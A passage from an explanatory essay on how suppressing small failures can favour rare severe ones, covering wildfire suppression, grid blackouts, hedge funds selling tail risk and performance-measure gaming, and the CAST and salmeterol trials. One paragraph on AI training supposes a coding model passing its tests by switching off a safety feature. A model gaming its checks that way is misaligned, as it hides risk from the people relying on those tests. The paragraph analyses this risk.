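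Compared with no suppression, maximum suppression more than doubled the average share of a fire's area that burned at high severity. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the model, climate change would take 102 years to produce the same rise, at the rate of drying expected under a high-emissions scenario. The largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. In the United States, where most fires are aggressively suppressed, the actual figure is 98%.

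Maximum suppression still reduced the total area burned, so these figures do not show that it made severe fires more common. They describe only the fires that remained. In that respect suppression bias is closer to concealment than to build-up, although the mild fires really are gone. Suppression prevented most burning in mild years but much less in harsh, dry ones. As the simulated climate warmed, the area burned doubled every 14 years under maximum suppression and every 39 years without it. A society that relied on suppression would see its fire problem grow faster, though from a lower starting point.

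The bias also depends on which fires crews fight hardest. Kreider and colleagues tested a policy that let low-intensity fires spread and concentrated on hotter ones that crews could still control. Averaged across the range of dryness, the share of area burned at high severity was 17% lower than with no suppression. They acknowledge that this policy is not always safe or practical, and that it exposes people to light smoke more often. Their model assumed continuous, uniform fuel within each fire. It also left out fuel build-up between fires, so they think it may underestimate suppression's total effect.

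### Designing for the likely spark

Careful design can also lead to large fires. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle arranged trees and firebreaks on a 32-by-32 grid where sparks landed much more often in some places than in others. They maximised the yield, the average share of the grid still covered by trees after one spark. The best designs put many firebreaks where sparks were common and few where they were rare, so most fires were small, but a spark in an unlikely place could burn a very large patch. Fire sizes had a power-law tail even though the distribution of sparks was light-tailed.

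Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, worked out how large the patches should be in a continuous version of the model. Suppose sparks land around a certain point with density p, and the patch there has area s. The expected loss to fire, per unit of area, is p × s. Smaller patches need more firebreak for the land they enclose, which costs 2k/√s per unit of area, where k depends on the cost of building the breaks. The sum of the two losses is smallest when

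s = (k/p)^(2/3)

The best patch is 100 times larger where sparks are 1,000 times rarer. If sparks cluster around one spot in a normal distribution, fires at least 100 times larger are 1,000 times rarer. Real forest fires have an even heavier tail. In the measurements Newman and colleagues cite, fires 100 times larger are only about 10 times rarer.

Carlson and Doyle emphasise that these designs are fragile. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire spread to the next patch. If sparks start landing evenly across a forest designed for sparks in one area, large fires become more common than small ones, because sparks are more likely to land in large patches. This risk would not be visible in a long record of small fires under the old spark pattern.

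But for the same number of trees, the designed forests had much smaller fires on average than random ones, so the results are not evidence that design makes large fires more likely. In a large random forest covering 80% of the land, almost all the trees would form one cluster. About four sparks in five would burn nearly all of it, and the average yield would be about 16%. Carlson and Doyle achieved more than 90% with their designs. They also stress that their model is "at best remotely connected with forest management".

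The large fires in their designs come partly from the choice of goal. Maximising average yield treats the loss of 90% of the forest as exactly nine times as bad as the loss of 10%. Newman and colleagues instead gave the forester a risk-averse goal, maximising the average of

u(s) = (1 − s)^α/α

where s is the share of the forest lost. When α is 1, this is the same as maximising yield. With an α of −3, losing 90% counts as about 2,700 times as bad as losing 10%, and no gain elsewhere can compensate for losing everything. The forester then divides up the largest patches, which cuts off the tail of the fire sizes.

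On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield was 0.904 for the ordinary design, 0.900 with α at −3 and 0.888 with α at −5. Avoiding the worst fires therefore lowered the yield by less than 2%. Newman and colleagues note that the reduction could be larger in other models. They also conjecture that smaller patches would limit the damage from a faulty firebreak or a change in where sparks land, but did not test this. Their result suggests that a check based on average losses can be replaced with one that penalises extreme losses without lowering the yield much, provided the designer already knows where the rare sparks might land and how far a fire would spread.

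### Do real grids behave this way?

The simulation by David Newman and his co-authors treats the grid as a system that organises itself towards a critical state. Carreras and colleagues argued in 2004 that North American blackout records from 1984 to 1998 fit this description. Weron and Simonsen disagreed in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, after re-examining those records with four more years of data. In a self-organised critical system, the waiting times between blackouts should follow an exponential distribution, but they found too many long gaps. They also found that about 30% of blackouts came in July and August, a seasonal pattern that the earlier analysis had not detected.

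Weron and Simonsen confirmed that blackout sizes have a power-law tail, in which blackouts at least ten times as large are about ten times rarer. But other mechanisms can produce such a tail. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) attributes it to city sizes, since a few very large cities account for much of the demand, and finds that city sizes and blackout sizes have very similar tails. Some simulations do not produce a power law. In *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020), Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues discuss models in which blackouts are either very small or very large, and study how the pattern changes with the amount of overload lines can tolerate and the rules by which they fail.

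These objections weaken the case that real grids build up towards large blackouts, because a heavy tail is no longer good evidence of this build-up. They do not directly test the policy of preventing small cascades. A direct test would require following a grid for years after its operators adopted the policy, to see whether they used the apparent safety margin to carry more power. Even if grids organise themselves towards a critical state, large blackouts may be avoidable. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) examined maintenance strategies that suppress large blackouts by moving the grid away from that state.

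### Does fighting fires make later fires larger?

The evidence from real landscapes is mixed. *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes* (Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais, 1999) studied fire records since 1910 from nine shrub-dominated Californian counties. Average fire size did not increase in any of them. The largest 10% of fires accounted for 75% of the burned area up to 1950 and 79% afterwards, when firefighting was more effective. In Los Angeles County, the average fire shrank from 827 to 360 hectares between the two periods, while the number of recorded fires rose from 357 to 1,392. Agencies may have missed small fires early in the century, but fires over 1,000 hectares did not grow significantly in any county either.

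Two of the conditions for build-up were missing. People started more fires as the population grew, so suppression had not reduced the total area burned, and old brush had not generally accumulated. Fuel also mattered less in the largest fires, because winds of more than 100 kilometres per hour could drive them through both young and old brush. In the Santa Monica Mountains, 38% of the vegetation burned in fires larger than 5,000 hectares was between 11 and 20 years old, more than twice the share of any older age group.

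Keeley and colleagues also criticise a widely cited comparison with Baja California, where a nine-year satellite record showed slightly fewer fires of 5,000 to 10,000 hectares than in southern California. Other writers attributed this to less fire suppression in Mexico, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the original study did not rule out terrain, climate and land use as causes.

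Keeley and colleagues contrast brushland with the conifer forests of the western United States, where frequent fires used to thin the forest without killing most of the trees. Firefighters excluded almost all of these fires, and fuel accumulated to hazardous levels. There is similar evidence from Canada. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities in the Canadian boreal forest* (2020) examined the land around 160 communities and found that 54.4% had less recently burned forest nearby than the surrounding region, while 15% had more. Recently burned forest is usually less flammable, so the deficit suggests greater danger, although the study compared fuel and did not measure later fires.

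Suppression can also reduce large fires, at least for a time. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes in Mediterranean Landscapes* (Brotons, Aquilué and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence of this from Canada and the Mediterranean, and evidence that intense suppression may produce unusually large fires in the long run. The study compared a simulation of Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, with eleven years of actual fires after the region improved its firefighting. In at least two of the three subregions, the simulation reproduced the observed fires only when it included suppression. However, eleven years may be too short to reveal a build-up of fuel. The review *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* says that long-term monitoring of suppression's effects is still rare and the results undetermined.

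Where fuel does build up, letting small fires burn may reduce the danger only if a large area burns. *Using Unplanned Fires to Help Suppressing Future Large Fires in Mediterranean Forests* (Regos, Aquilué and colleagues, 2014) simulated 50 years in Catalonia under policies that allowed different amounts of burning in years of mild weather. Recently burned land gave firefighters places to stop later fires in dangerous years. With no active firefighting in mild years, the share of the potential burned area that they could save in dangerous years rose from 22% to as much as 50% across the scenarios. But the area exposed to fire in a typical mild year rose from about 6,500 hectares to 52,000. Regos and colleagues concluded that this approach would require a disproportionately large area to burn in mild years, and recommended combining it with other ways of reducing fuel.

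## Investment strategies that earn steadily and then collapse

An investment fund can exchange small losses for a large one in an afternoon, whereas a forest takes years to accumulate fuel. The fund does this by selling insurance against a rare event. It earns steady profits from the premiums, but when the event happens, it may lose many years of premiums or everything it has. This kind of exchange is easiest to see in finance, because both sides of it have a market price.

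### Selling insurance against a rare event

Suppose a fund with $100 million insures other investors against a market crash that has a 5% chance of happening each year. It collects $5.26 million in premiums and promises to pay out its entire $105.26 million if the crash comes. In 95% of years the fund grows by 5.3%, and in the other 5% it loses everything. Its average gain is zero, because 95% of $105.26 million is $100 million.

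If the fund repeats this every year, its chance of surviving for five years is 0.95⁵, or 77%. A surviving fund holds $129 million and has never had a losing year. If 100 such funds sold insurance against unrelated events, about 77 would have clean five-year records and 23 would have closed. If they all sold insurance against the same crash, there would be a 77% chance that all of them had clean records, so comparing them would not reveal the risk. Longer records improve estimates of the risk only slowly. Lo (2001) calculates in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* that estimating a 5% yearly risk to within two percentage points would take 475 years of data.

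Selling insurance can be a sound business. Lo points out that catastrophe reinsurers, which insure other insurers against disasters, take on this kind of risk knowingly and set aside reserves for it. If they charge more than the fair premium, they earn a profit on average. The danger comes when investors mistake the premiums for evidence of skill and keep nothing in reserve.

Buying protection against large losses makes a fund's ordinary results look worse. For a fund whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 75%, Lo estimates that a guarantee against losing more than 20% in a year costs 15.4% of the fund. Until a large loss occurs, a manager who buys that guarantee every year will report lower returns than one who doesn't.

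### Capital Decimation Partners

Investors often compare funds by their Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average return above that of a safe asset, such as government bonds, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A high ratio is supposed to mean a large reward for little risk. In the example above, if the safe asset pays nothing, the insurance fund's true ratio is zero, because its average gain is zero and its standard deviation is 23%. But a surviving fund's record shows the same 5.3% gain every year, so its measured standard deviation is zero and its measured Sharpe ratio is infinite.

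Funds can sell this kind of insurance through put options. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike. If the strike is below the current price, the option is "out of the money", and it pays nothing unless the price falls below the strike. If that never happens, the seller keeps the whole premium as profit.

Using market prices from 1992 to 1999, Lo simulated a hypothetical hedge fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that did nothing but sell such options. Hedge funds are lightly regulated and often don't tell investors how they invest. Each month the fund sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of American shares, with strikes about 7% below the index and at most three months to expiry.

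The fund first sold 2,300 contracts with a strike of 360, when the index was at 387. At $4.625 per unit of the index and 100 units per contract, the premiums came to about $1.06 million, on capital of $10 million. If the index had fallen by 20% before the options expired, the fund would have owed $11.6 million, more than its capital and premiums combined.

| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
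|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

Up to July 1998, the fund lost money in only 2 of 79 months, and the larger loss was 2.8%. It then lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, or about 32% over the two months. Gains of 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November more than made up for this, and the fund finished the year up 87.3%. Despite its name, the fund never collapses in the simulation, because the index never fell far enough in those eight years. The simulation shows how good a fragile fund's record can look, but not how often such funds fail.

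Publishing a fund's holdings may not reveal the problem. Lo describes a second hypothetical fund that owns only shares and cash, but matches the profits and losses of a put seller by buying more of a company's shares as their price falls. When one company's shares fell from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. An investor who saw the trades might take them for ordinary bargain hunting, especially if the fund did the same with the shares of 500 companies.

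### Improving the score without skill

Lo chose a strategy that happened to score well. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, instead worked out which strategy gives the highest possible Sharpe ratio to a manager with no skill at all. For each state in which the market might end up, the best return above the safe rate is

x = m + γ(1 − q/p)

where m is the average of x over all the states, p is the true probability of that state, and q is the probability implied by market prices. The number γ is positive and sets the scale. If insurance against a crash costs four times what its probability justifies, q/p is 4, and the return in a crash is 3γ below average. But q/p can never be less than zero, so the return can never be more than γ above average. The highest score therefore comes from a strategy with limited gains and very large losses in the states that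 people pay most to insure against.

A manager can come close to this pattern by selling out-of-the-money puts, which creates the large losses, together with call options. The calls give buyers the right to buy at a fixed price, so the fund gives up its largest gains. Giving up those gains raises the Sharpe ratio because the standard deviation, which the ratio uses to measure risk, increases with unusually good months as well as unusually bad ones. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the coming year. Using American share prices from 1981 to 1999, they found that this analyst would typically have earned about 64% a year and never lost money. Yet in half of the industries the Sharpe ratio would probably not have been much above 3, because the size of the gains varied from year to year.

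They also found that a manager who can adjust the strategy over time can raise the score by borrowing to take larger positions after a poor spell, which adds risk when the fund is already doing badly.

Other popular measures have similar weaknesses. Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, report that gaming can affect them substantially even when trading is expensive. They also show that, under certain conditions, there is a measure that managers cannot manipulate. It resembles the average of a power function of the returns, so it can penalise huge losses heavily, as the goal of Newman and colleagues' risk-averse forester did. However, it is calculated from the fund's history, so a fund that has been lucky enough to avoid its crash will score well until the crash comes.

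### Why pay contracts do not screen out imitators

Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* why investors can't easily discourage such strategies by changing how managers are paid. They consider a skilled manager who reliably beats a benchmark, such as government bonds, by 10% a year, and an unskilled manager who wants to produce the same record.

The unskilled manager starts with $100 million and sells options that will require a payment of $110 million if some event occurs. If the event has a 9.1% chance, the options sell for about $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to cover the payment. If the event doesn't occur, the fund has beaten its benchmark by 10%, and if it does, the fund is empty. A manager who repeats this every year has a 38.6% chance of lasting ten years. Until the fund fails, its record is identical to the skilled manager's. Foster and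 Young prove that the same method can imitate any series of returns above the benchmark. The chance of success is at least one divided by the total growth the manager wants to fake.

Hedge funds typically charge about 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the profit above a benchmark. If each fund starts with $100 million and bonds pay 5%, the imitator can expect to earn more than $40 million in fees over ten years, and the skilled manager more than $80 million. The imitator's investors pay these fees for returns that, on average, are no better than the bonds'.

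Foster and Young then test the usual remedies. Some contracts pay a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous highest value, but the imitator's fund meets that condition every year until it fails. Delaying the bonus until the end of the ten years doesn't remove the incentive either. They give the expected bonus as $43.3 million, but by their own formula this is the amount paid if the fund survives. With a 38.6% chance of survival, the expected bonus is about $16.7 million, on top of the yearly charges. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund also fails to separate imitators from skilled managers. The options are a fair bet, so the imitator's own stake breaks even on average, and the imitator still collects the fees.

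Penalties cannot deter imitators without also deterring skilled managers, even though an imitator's fund will probably fail within ten years. Managers would have to deposit the penalty in advance to make it enforceable. A skilled manager could have invested a $10 million deposit and made an extra $15.9 million over ten years, so he will not take the job for a fee below $15.9 million. At that fee, the imitator has a 38.6% chance of gaining $15.9 million and a 61.4% chance of losing his $10 million deposit, so he breaks even on average. Any higher fee would attract him as well as the skilled manager.

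This argument assumes that the imitator cares only about average earnings, but many managers would dislike a 61.4% chance of losing $10 million and their careers. Foster and Young reply that a manager can reduce this personal risk by running several apparently separate funds, each insuring against a different event.

Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, reach the same result for contracts that take back earlier bonuses after a loss. They contrast pay with performance measures, some of which can't be manipulated. A likely reason for the difference is that a score can fall as far as the loss warrants, while a manager can lose only what he has. They conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone, so investors also need to know what the managers hold and how they trade.

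Better contracts may still reduce the gambling. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* finds that impatient managers are more likely to take hidden tail risks. It proposes long-term contracts in which payment dates depend on the manager's cumulative results. These contracts are meant to keep skilled managers from gambling, which is easier than identifying unskilled ones.

### Value at risk and the losses beyond it

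Banks and funds also try to control large losses directly, often with a measure called value at risk. This is the loss that a portfolio has only a small chance, such as 5%, of exceeding over a given period. From January 1998, regulators allowed large banks to use value at risk in deciding how much capital to hold against market losses.

Value at risk does not measure how large the losses beyond its cutoff might be. Suppose the insurance fund's yearly chance of ruin is 4% instead of 5%. Its value at risk at the 5% level is then no loss, because it loses money in only 4% of years. But its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of years, is 79% of the fund.

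Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study how a manager invests under a limit on value at risk. In a simplified version of their model, a manager has $100 million and the market outcome can be good, bad or terrible, with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The manager can buy or sell claims that each pay $1 in only one outcome. A claim costs 65 cents for the good outcome, 22.5 cents for the bad one and 12.5 cents for the terrible one. The last costs two and a half times its expected payout of 5 cents, because a dollar is worth most when everyone else is losing money. If the manager values equal percentage gains equally, the best portfolios are as follows, in millions of dollars.

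| | Good (80%) | Bad (15%) | Terrible (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 123.1 | 66.7 | 40.0 | 110.5 |
| Value at risk no more than 10 | 115.5 | 90.0 | 37.5 | 107.8 |
| Expected shortfall no more than 30 | 116.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 106.9 |

The value-at-risk limit requires the fund to be worth at least $90 million in all but 5% of cases. The manager insures the bad outcome up to that amount and pays for the insurance by holding less in the other two outcomes. The chance of losing more than $10 million falls from 20% to 5%, but the loss in the terrible outcome grows from $60 million to $62.5 million. Basak and Shapiro prove that a manager under such a limit always leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, up to exactly the permitted probability, because they cost the most to insure.

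The limit can also encourage gambling. When the market has fallen and the deadline is near, the manager may hold more shares than a manager with no limit would, hoping to get the fund back above the required value. If the bet fails, the fund ends up in the 5% of cases where the limit allows a shortfall of any size.

In the example, the limit on expected shortfall cuts the loss in the terrible outcome to $30 million and lowers the fund's average value by less than $1 million compared with the value-at-risk limit. But the fund also loses $30 million in the bad outcome, which is three times as likely as the terrible one. Until the terrible outcome occurs, the manager under the value-at-risk limit has the better record.

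Basak and Shapiro test a similar alternative, a cap on the market value of all losses below the required level. Under realistic assumptions, a manager with a value-at-risk limit often loses between two and ten times as much in the worst states as a manager with this cap, but only 1% to 10% more than a manager with no limit. In this model, the value-at-risk limit makes the worst losses slightly larger, but its greater fault is that it doesn't reduce them as the cap would.

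Later work suggests that even the small increase depends on the assumptions. Basak and Shapiro assume that prices move smoothly, so a manager can keep adjusting the portfolio as the market falls. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* allows sudden price jumps and finds that the manager then insures more fully, which eases the problem. Basak and Shapiro also predict that value-at-risk limits make falling markets more volatile, while Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, find that the limits tend to reduce volatility, as regulators intended. An expected-shortfall limit can also fail, because a shortfall estimated from a record with no crash will not account for one.

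### Two losses and the records before them

In 1998 Integral Investment Management, a hedge fund in Dallas, boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. The Art Institute of Chicago later lost nearly $43 million with it. Goetzmann and colleagues take their account of the case from a February 2002 *Wall Street Journal* report. According to that report, the fund's manager and museum officials recalled him saying he could guarantee profits of 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets. The fund would lose money only if the shares behind its options fell by more than 30%.

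Goetzmann and colleagues think the fund's results came partly from selling puts, and that the museum might have avoided the loss had it known about them. The manager's reported description of the fund fits a seller of puts, but it doesn't establish that the options caused the loss. By that description, the museum knew that a large enough fall in the market would hurt the fund, so the risk was not entirely hidden. The museum seems to have misjudged what it was buying, as the assurance made a promise to bear losses in a crash sound like protection from one.

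In August 1998, Russia defaulted on its government debt, investors around the world rushed into safer assets, and many institutions suffered losses at once. Before then, many hedge funds had seemed a good way to spread risk, because their returns were barely correlated with each other or with the stock market. Lo writes that many of these correlations went from 0 to 1 overnight.

He gives a simple model of how this can happen. Two funds have unrelated returns, except that in one period out of 1,000 a shock hits both, with a variance ten times that of their ordinary returns. Over a long record their correlation is about 0.01, which looks like independence. During the shock it is about 0.91, so an investor who divided money between the two funds would have almost no protection then.

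There was some warning of this in the records of real hedge funds. Lo measured how indices of hedge-fund returns from the late 1990s moved with the S&P 500, treating rising and falling markets separately. Funds investing in emerging-market shares gained only 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 but lost 1.49% for each 1% fall. Selling put options produces a similarly lopsided pattern. Foster and Young cite evidence that many funds investing in shares have returns of this kind, but add that this doesn't prove their managers intended it.

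Lo says that before 1998 few managers or investors had systematically allowed for markets moving together, which implies that they misjudged the risk behind that year's losses. Basak and Shapiro note that many of the banks and funds involved appear to have used value at risk, and suggest that the losses could have resulted from a rational response to it. In that case the managers knowingly left the worst states uninsured. The losses alone don't show which explanation is right, because both predict good results followed by a large loss. Other evidence favours risk models. In one sample of hedge funds, those that used formal models of portfolio risk did better in the worst months of 2008 than those that did not, though more careful managers may have been more likely to use them.

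### When the comparison holds outside finance

Fund managers are under unusual pressure to produce a good record, because good results attract new investors, whose money brings in further fees. *Indirect Incentives of Hedge Fund Managers* (Lim, Sensoy and Weisbach, 2016) estimates that, for the average hedge fund, this incentive is at least 1.4 times as strong as the direct incentive from performance fees and the manager's own stake. Managers can also exchange frequent small losses for a rare large one on an open market, at a known price, and leave most of the large loss to their clients. A nurse or a safety inspector may face a target too, but usually has no comparable way to make such an exchange, and may suffer personally if the large failure happens.

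However, the pattern can arise without anyone choosing the gamble, if investors pick funds by their records. Foster and Young point out that it makes little difference to investors whether a manager is deceiving them or has mistaken luck for skill. Suppose 50 funds sell insurance with a 5% chance of ruin each year, while another 50 invest honestly and have a 30% chance of a losing year. Investors drop any fund that has a losing year. After five years, about 39 of the insurance sellers remain but only 8 of the honest funds, so insurance sellers make up 82% of the funds that investors still trust.

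Databases of fund returns can have a similar bias, because few keep the histories of closed funds. Lo calculates that if 30 funds all have a true Sharpe ratio of zero, the best will show a ratio of about 2 by luck alone.

Training an AI model resembles this selection more than it resembles a manager's choice. The model collects no fees, but training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, even if the model has no notion of a gamble. The comparison holds only if some available behaviour reduces visible failures but risks rare, severe ones, and scores better than careful work. A coding model may meet both conditions if it can pass its tests by switching off an inconvenient safety feature, but it does not if it can pass them only by writing correct code.

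## Drug trials in which the warning sign improved and deaths rose

Randomised trials show roughly what would have happened without a drug, a test nobody can run on a collapsed hedge fund's strategy. Chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo (a dummy treatment). Deaths can take years to accumulate, so researchers often measure a physical sign, called a surrogate, instead. In two well-known cases, trials also counted deaths and found more of them among patients whose signs or symptoms a drug had improved.

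### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, making its lower chambers sometimes contract too early. These extra beats often cause no symptoms, but survivors who have them are more likely to die suddenly. They can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Doctors therefore had good reason to think that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, and several drugs could suppress them.

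The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients with at least six extra beats an hour. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how 2,309 patients first tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while a portable monitor recorded their heartbeats. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients, who had therefore passed the check, entered the main trial, which randomly assigned each of them to stay on the active drug or switch to a placebo.

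The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early because too many patients on those drugs were dying. The final results covered 1,498 patients over a mean of ten months (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm) | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac deaths | 17 | 5 |
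| Non-cardiac deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The difference is about one extra death for every 21 patients on the drugs. If the drugs had no effect on arrhythmic deaths, a gap as large as the one observed in those deaths would arise by chance only about four times in 10,000.

Non-lethal problems such as fainting, angina, heart failure, further heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common in both groups, so routine monitoring would not have revealed the danger. A doctor with 21 such patients on the drugs would have seen their extra beats disappear and no unusual number of other problems. On average, about 1.8 of the patients would have died over ten months, compared with 0.7 without the drugs, and the doctor would probably have blamed the extra death on the heart disease.

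According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in patients with heart disease. But only a comparison with untreated patients could show whether the drug's benefits outweighed this harm.

The trial continued as CAST-II, which tested only moricizine and enrolled patients at higher risk. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the new design added a placebo group for the first two weeks, when doctors were adjusting the dose. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The original design could not have measured this early harm, because every patient took an active drug before randomisation.

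### Whether suppressing the beats caused the deaths

Randomisation in CAST shows that the drugs increased deaths, but not that they did so by suppressing extra heartbeats, and the final report left the mechanism unknown. So although CAST resembles the trade route, with many harmless extra beats exchanged for a few deaths, it may not be an example of it. The beats may have been only a symptom of a damaged heart, and the drugs may have removed that symptom while harming patients in a separate way. That would be causal Goodhart, because treating the beats would break their link with the risk of death.

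Suppose half of all patients have badly damaged hearts. Of these, 80% have frequent extra beats and 10% die within a year. Of the other half, 20% have frequent extra beats and 2% die within a year. Within each half, patients with and without the beats are equally likely to die. Across all patients, 8.4% of those with frequent extra beats die, compared with 3.6% of the rest. The beats are therefore a useful warning sign, but removing them would not prevent any deaths. If a drug removes them all and adds one percentage point of risk for every patient, deaths rise from 6% to 7%.

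In later research on the separate harm, *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment* (Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues, 1995) investigated whether the drugs became more dangerous when part of the heart muscle was short of blood. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, but killed more often. On this account, the drugs made emergencies more lethal, so counting emergencies would not reveal the harm.

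The results for moricizine also suggest that suppression itself was not the main cause of the deaths. In the long-term phase of CAST-II, 49 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest from an arrhythmia, against 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. If suppressing the beats had killed the patients in the first trial, moricizine should have caused a large excess of long-term deaths too. The comparison is imperfect because the second trial enrolled different patients and may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

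Statisticians use the term surrogate paradox for a treatment that improves a surrogate, which in turn goes with better outcomes, but makes the outcome itself worse. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) calls the anti-arrhythmia drugs its most famous case. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, taken from Parast and others, that together rule it out. Applied to CAST, they are as follows:

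- With or without the drug, patients with fewer extra beats survive at least as well as those with more.
- The drug does not increase the number of extra beats.
- Among patients with the same number of extra beats, those on the drug survive at least as well as those not taking it.

The drugs met the second condition, so at least one of the others must have failed. A separate harm from the drugs would violate the third. Heart monitoring cannot test that condition, because it concerns differences in survival between patients with the same monitor readings. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) warns that a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule out the paradox either. The paradox can occur even if the extra beats cause some deaths, provided the drug adds more risk than it removes.

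### What a comparison without randomisation would have found

A later analysis of patients from both trials compared 1,778 who had easily suppressed arrhythmias with 1,173 whose arrhythmias were hard to suppress. The first group had a 41% lower risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest. Their hearts were healthier in some respects, but their risk was still 34% lower after adjustment for such differences.

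This finding shows how doctors could have reached the opposite conclusion from CAST in good faith. In the first trial, patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed were more than twice as likely to die if they stayed on the drug as if they switched to a placebo. But a doctor who gave every patient the drugs would have found that those who responded well lived longer than those who did not. The doctor would naturally have inferred that suppression had saved them, when they had responded well because their hearts were healthier to begin with.

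Philosophers of medicine often use CAST to argue that doctors should trust statistics on outcomes over reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses an objection from Holman, who attributes the episode to massive bias from drug industry sponsorship and thinks it is too weak a basis for that general rule. Both sides agree that the drugs were harmful, but they disagree about why the medical profession had believed in them.

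The result may not apply to all heart patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that most patients in CAST had recently had a heart attack, and that only 19% had received angioplasty and 19% bypass surgery to restore the heart's blood supply. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that guidelines went beyond the evidence when they extended the warning to other kinds of heart disease.

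### Salmeterol and deaths from asthma

During an asthma attack, the muscles around the airways tighten, and the airways are often inflamed as well. Salmeterol, a long-acting beta agonist, relaxes the muscles. Inhaled steroids treat the inflammation. A patient who takes only salmeterol may therefore breathe more easily while the inflammation continues.

*Serevent nationwide surveillance study* (Castle, Fuller and colleagues, 1993) compared salmeterol with salbutamol, a shorter-acting drug, in 25,180 British patients over 16 weeks. Patients on salmeterol were less likely to withdraw because their asthma was getting worse. Their rate of death from asthma was about three times as high, but there were too few deaths to rule out chance.

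*The Salmeterol Multicenter Asthma Research Trial* (SMART; Nelson, Weiss and colleagues, 2006) added either salmeterol or a placebo to the usual treatment of 26,355 American patients for 28 weeks.

| | Salmeterol (13,176 patients) | Placebo (13,179 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma-related deaths | 13 | 3 |
| All respiratory-related deaths | 24 | 11 |
| Deaths from any cause | 42 | 32 |
| Respiratory-related deaths or life-threatening episodes | 50 | 36 |
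| Patients admitted to hospital for any reason | 469 | 420 |

Patients on salmeterol again stayed in the trial longer before withdrawing because of worsening asthma. But ten more of them died of asthma than in the comparison group, or about one extra death for every 1,300 patients on the drug. A doctor could prescribe the drug for an entire career without noticing an increase that small.

This evidence is weaker than that from CAST. Only the increases in the first two rows of the table were statistically significant, and the trial's main outcome, in the fourth row, was not one of them. Nelson and colleagues had planned to observe 238 cases of that outcome but had only 86 when the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, ended the trial. The company cited difficulty in recruiting patients and preliminary findings among African Americans, who accounted for most of the imbalance. Most of the excess also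 occurred in 1998, for reasons that remain unclear. When the researchers included the six months after treatment, there were 15 asthma deaths against 6, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Long-acting beta agonists may also have caused harm short of death. *Meta-analysis*, which pooled 19 trials with 33,826 participants, found that the drugs increased attacks severe enough to require a hospital stay. Someone tracking hospital admissions across many patients might therefore have noticed a problem that patients' own reports of their symptoms masked.

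One possible mechanism resembles the relaxation route. *Beta-Adrenergic Agonists* suggests that patients who felt better on these drugs might stop taking their inhaled steroids, which would put them at risk of a severe attack. Among patients who reported using steroids at the start of SMART, 4 on salmeterol and 3 on placebo died of asthma. Among those who did not, 9 on salmeterol and none on placebo died of asthma. But Nelson and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing the results, and consider it inadequate for drawing conclusions. It also doesn't show whether anyone stopped taking steroids because they felt better.

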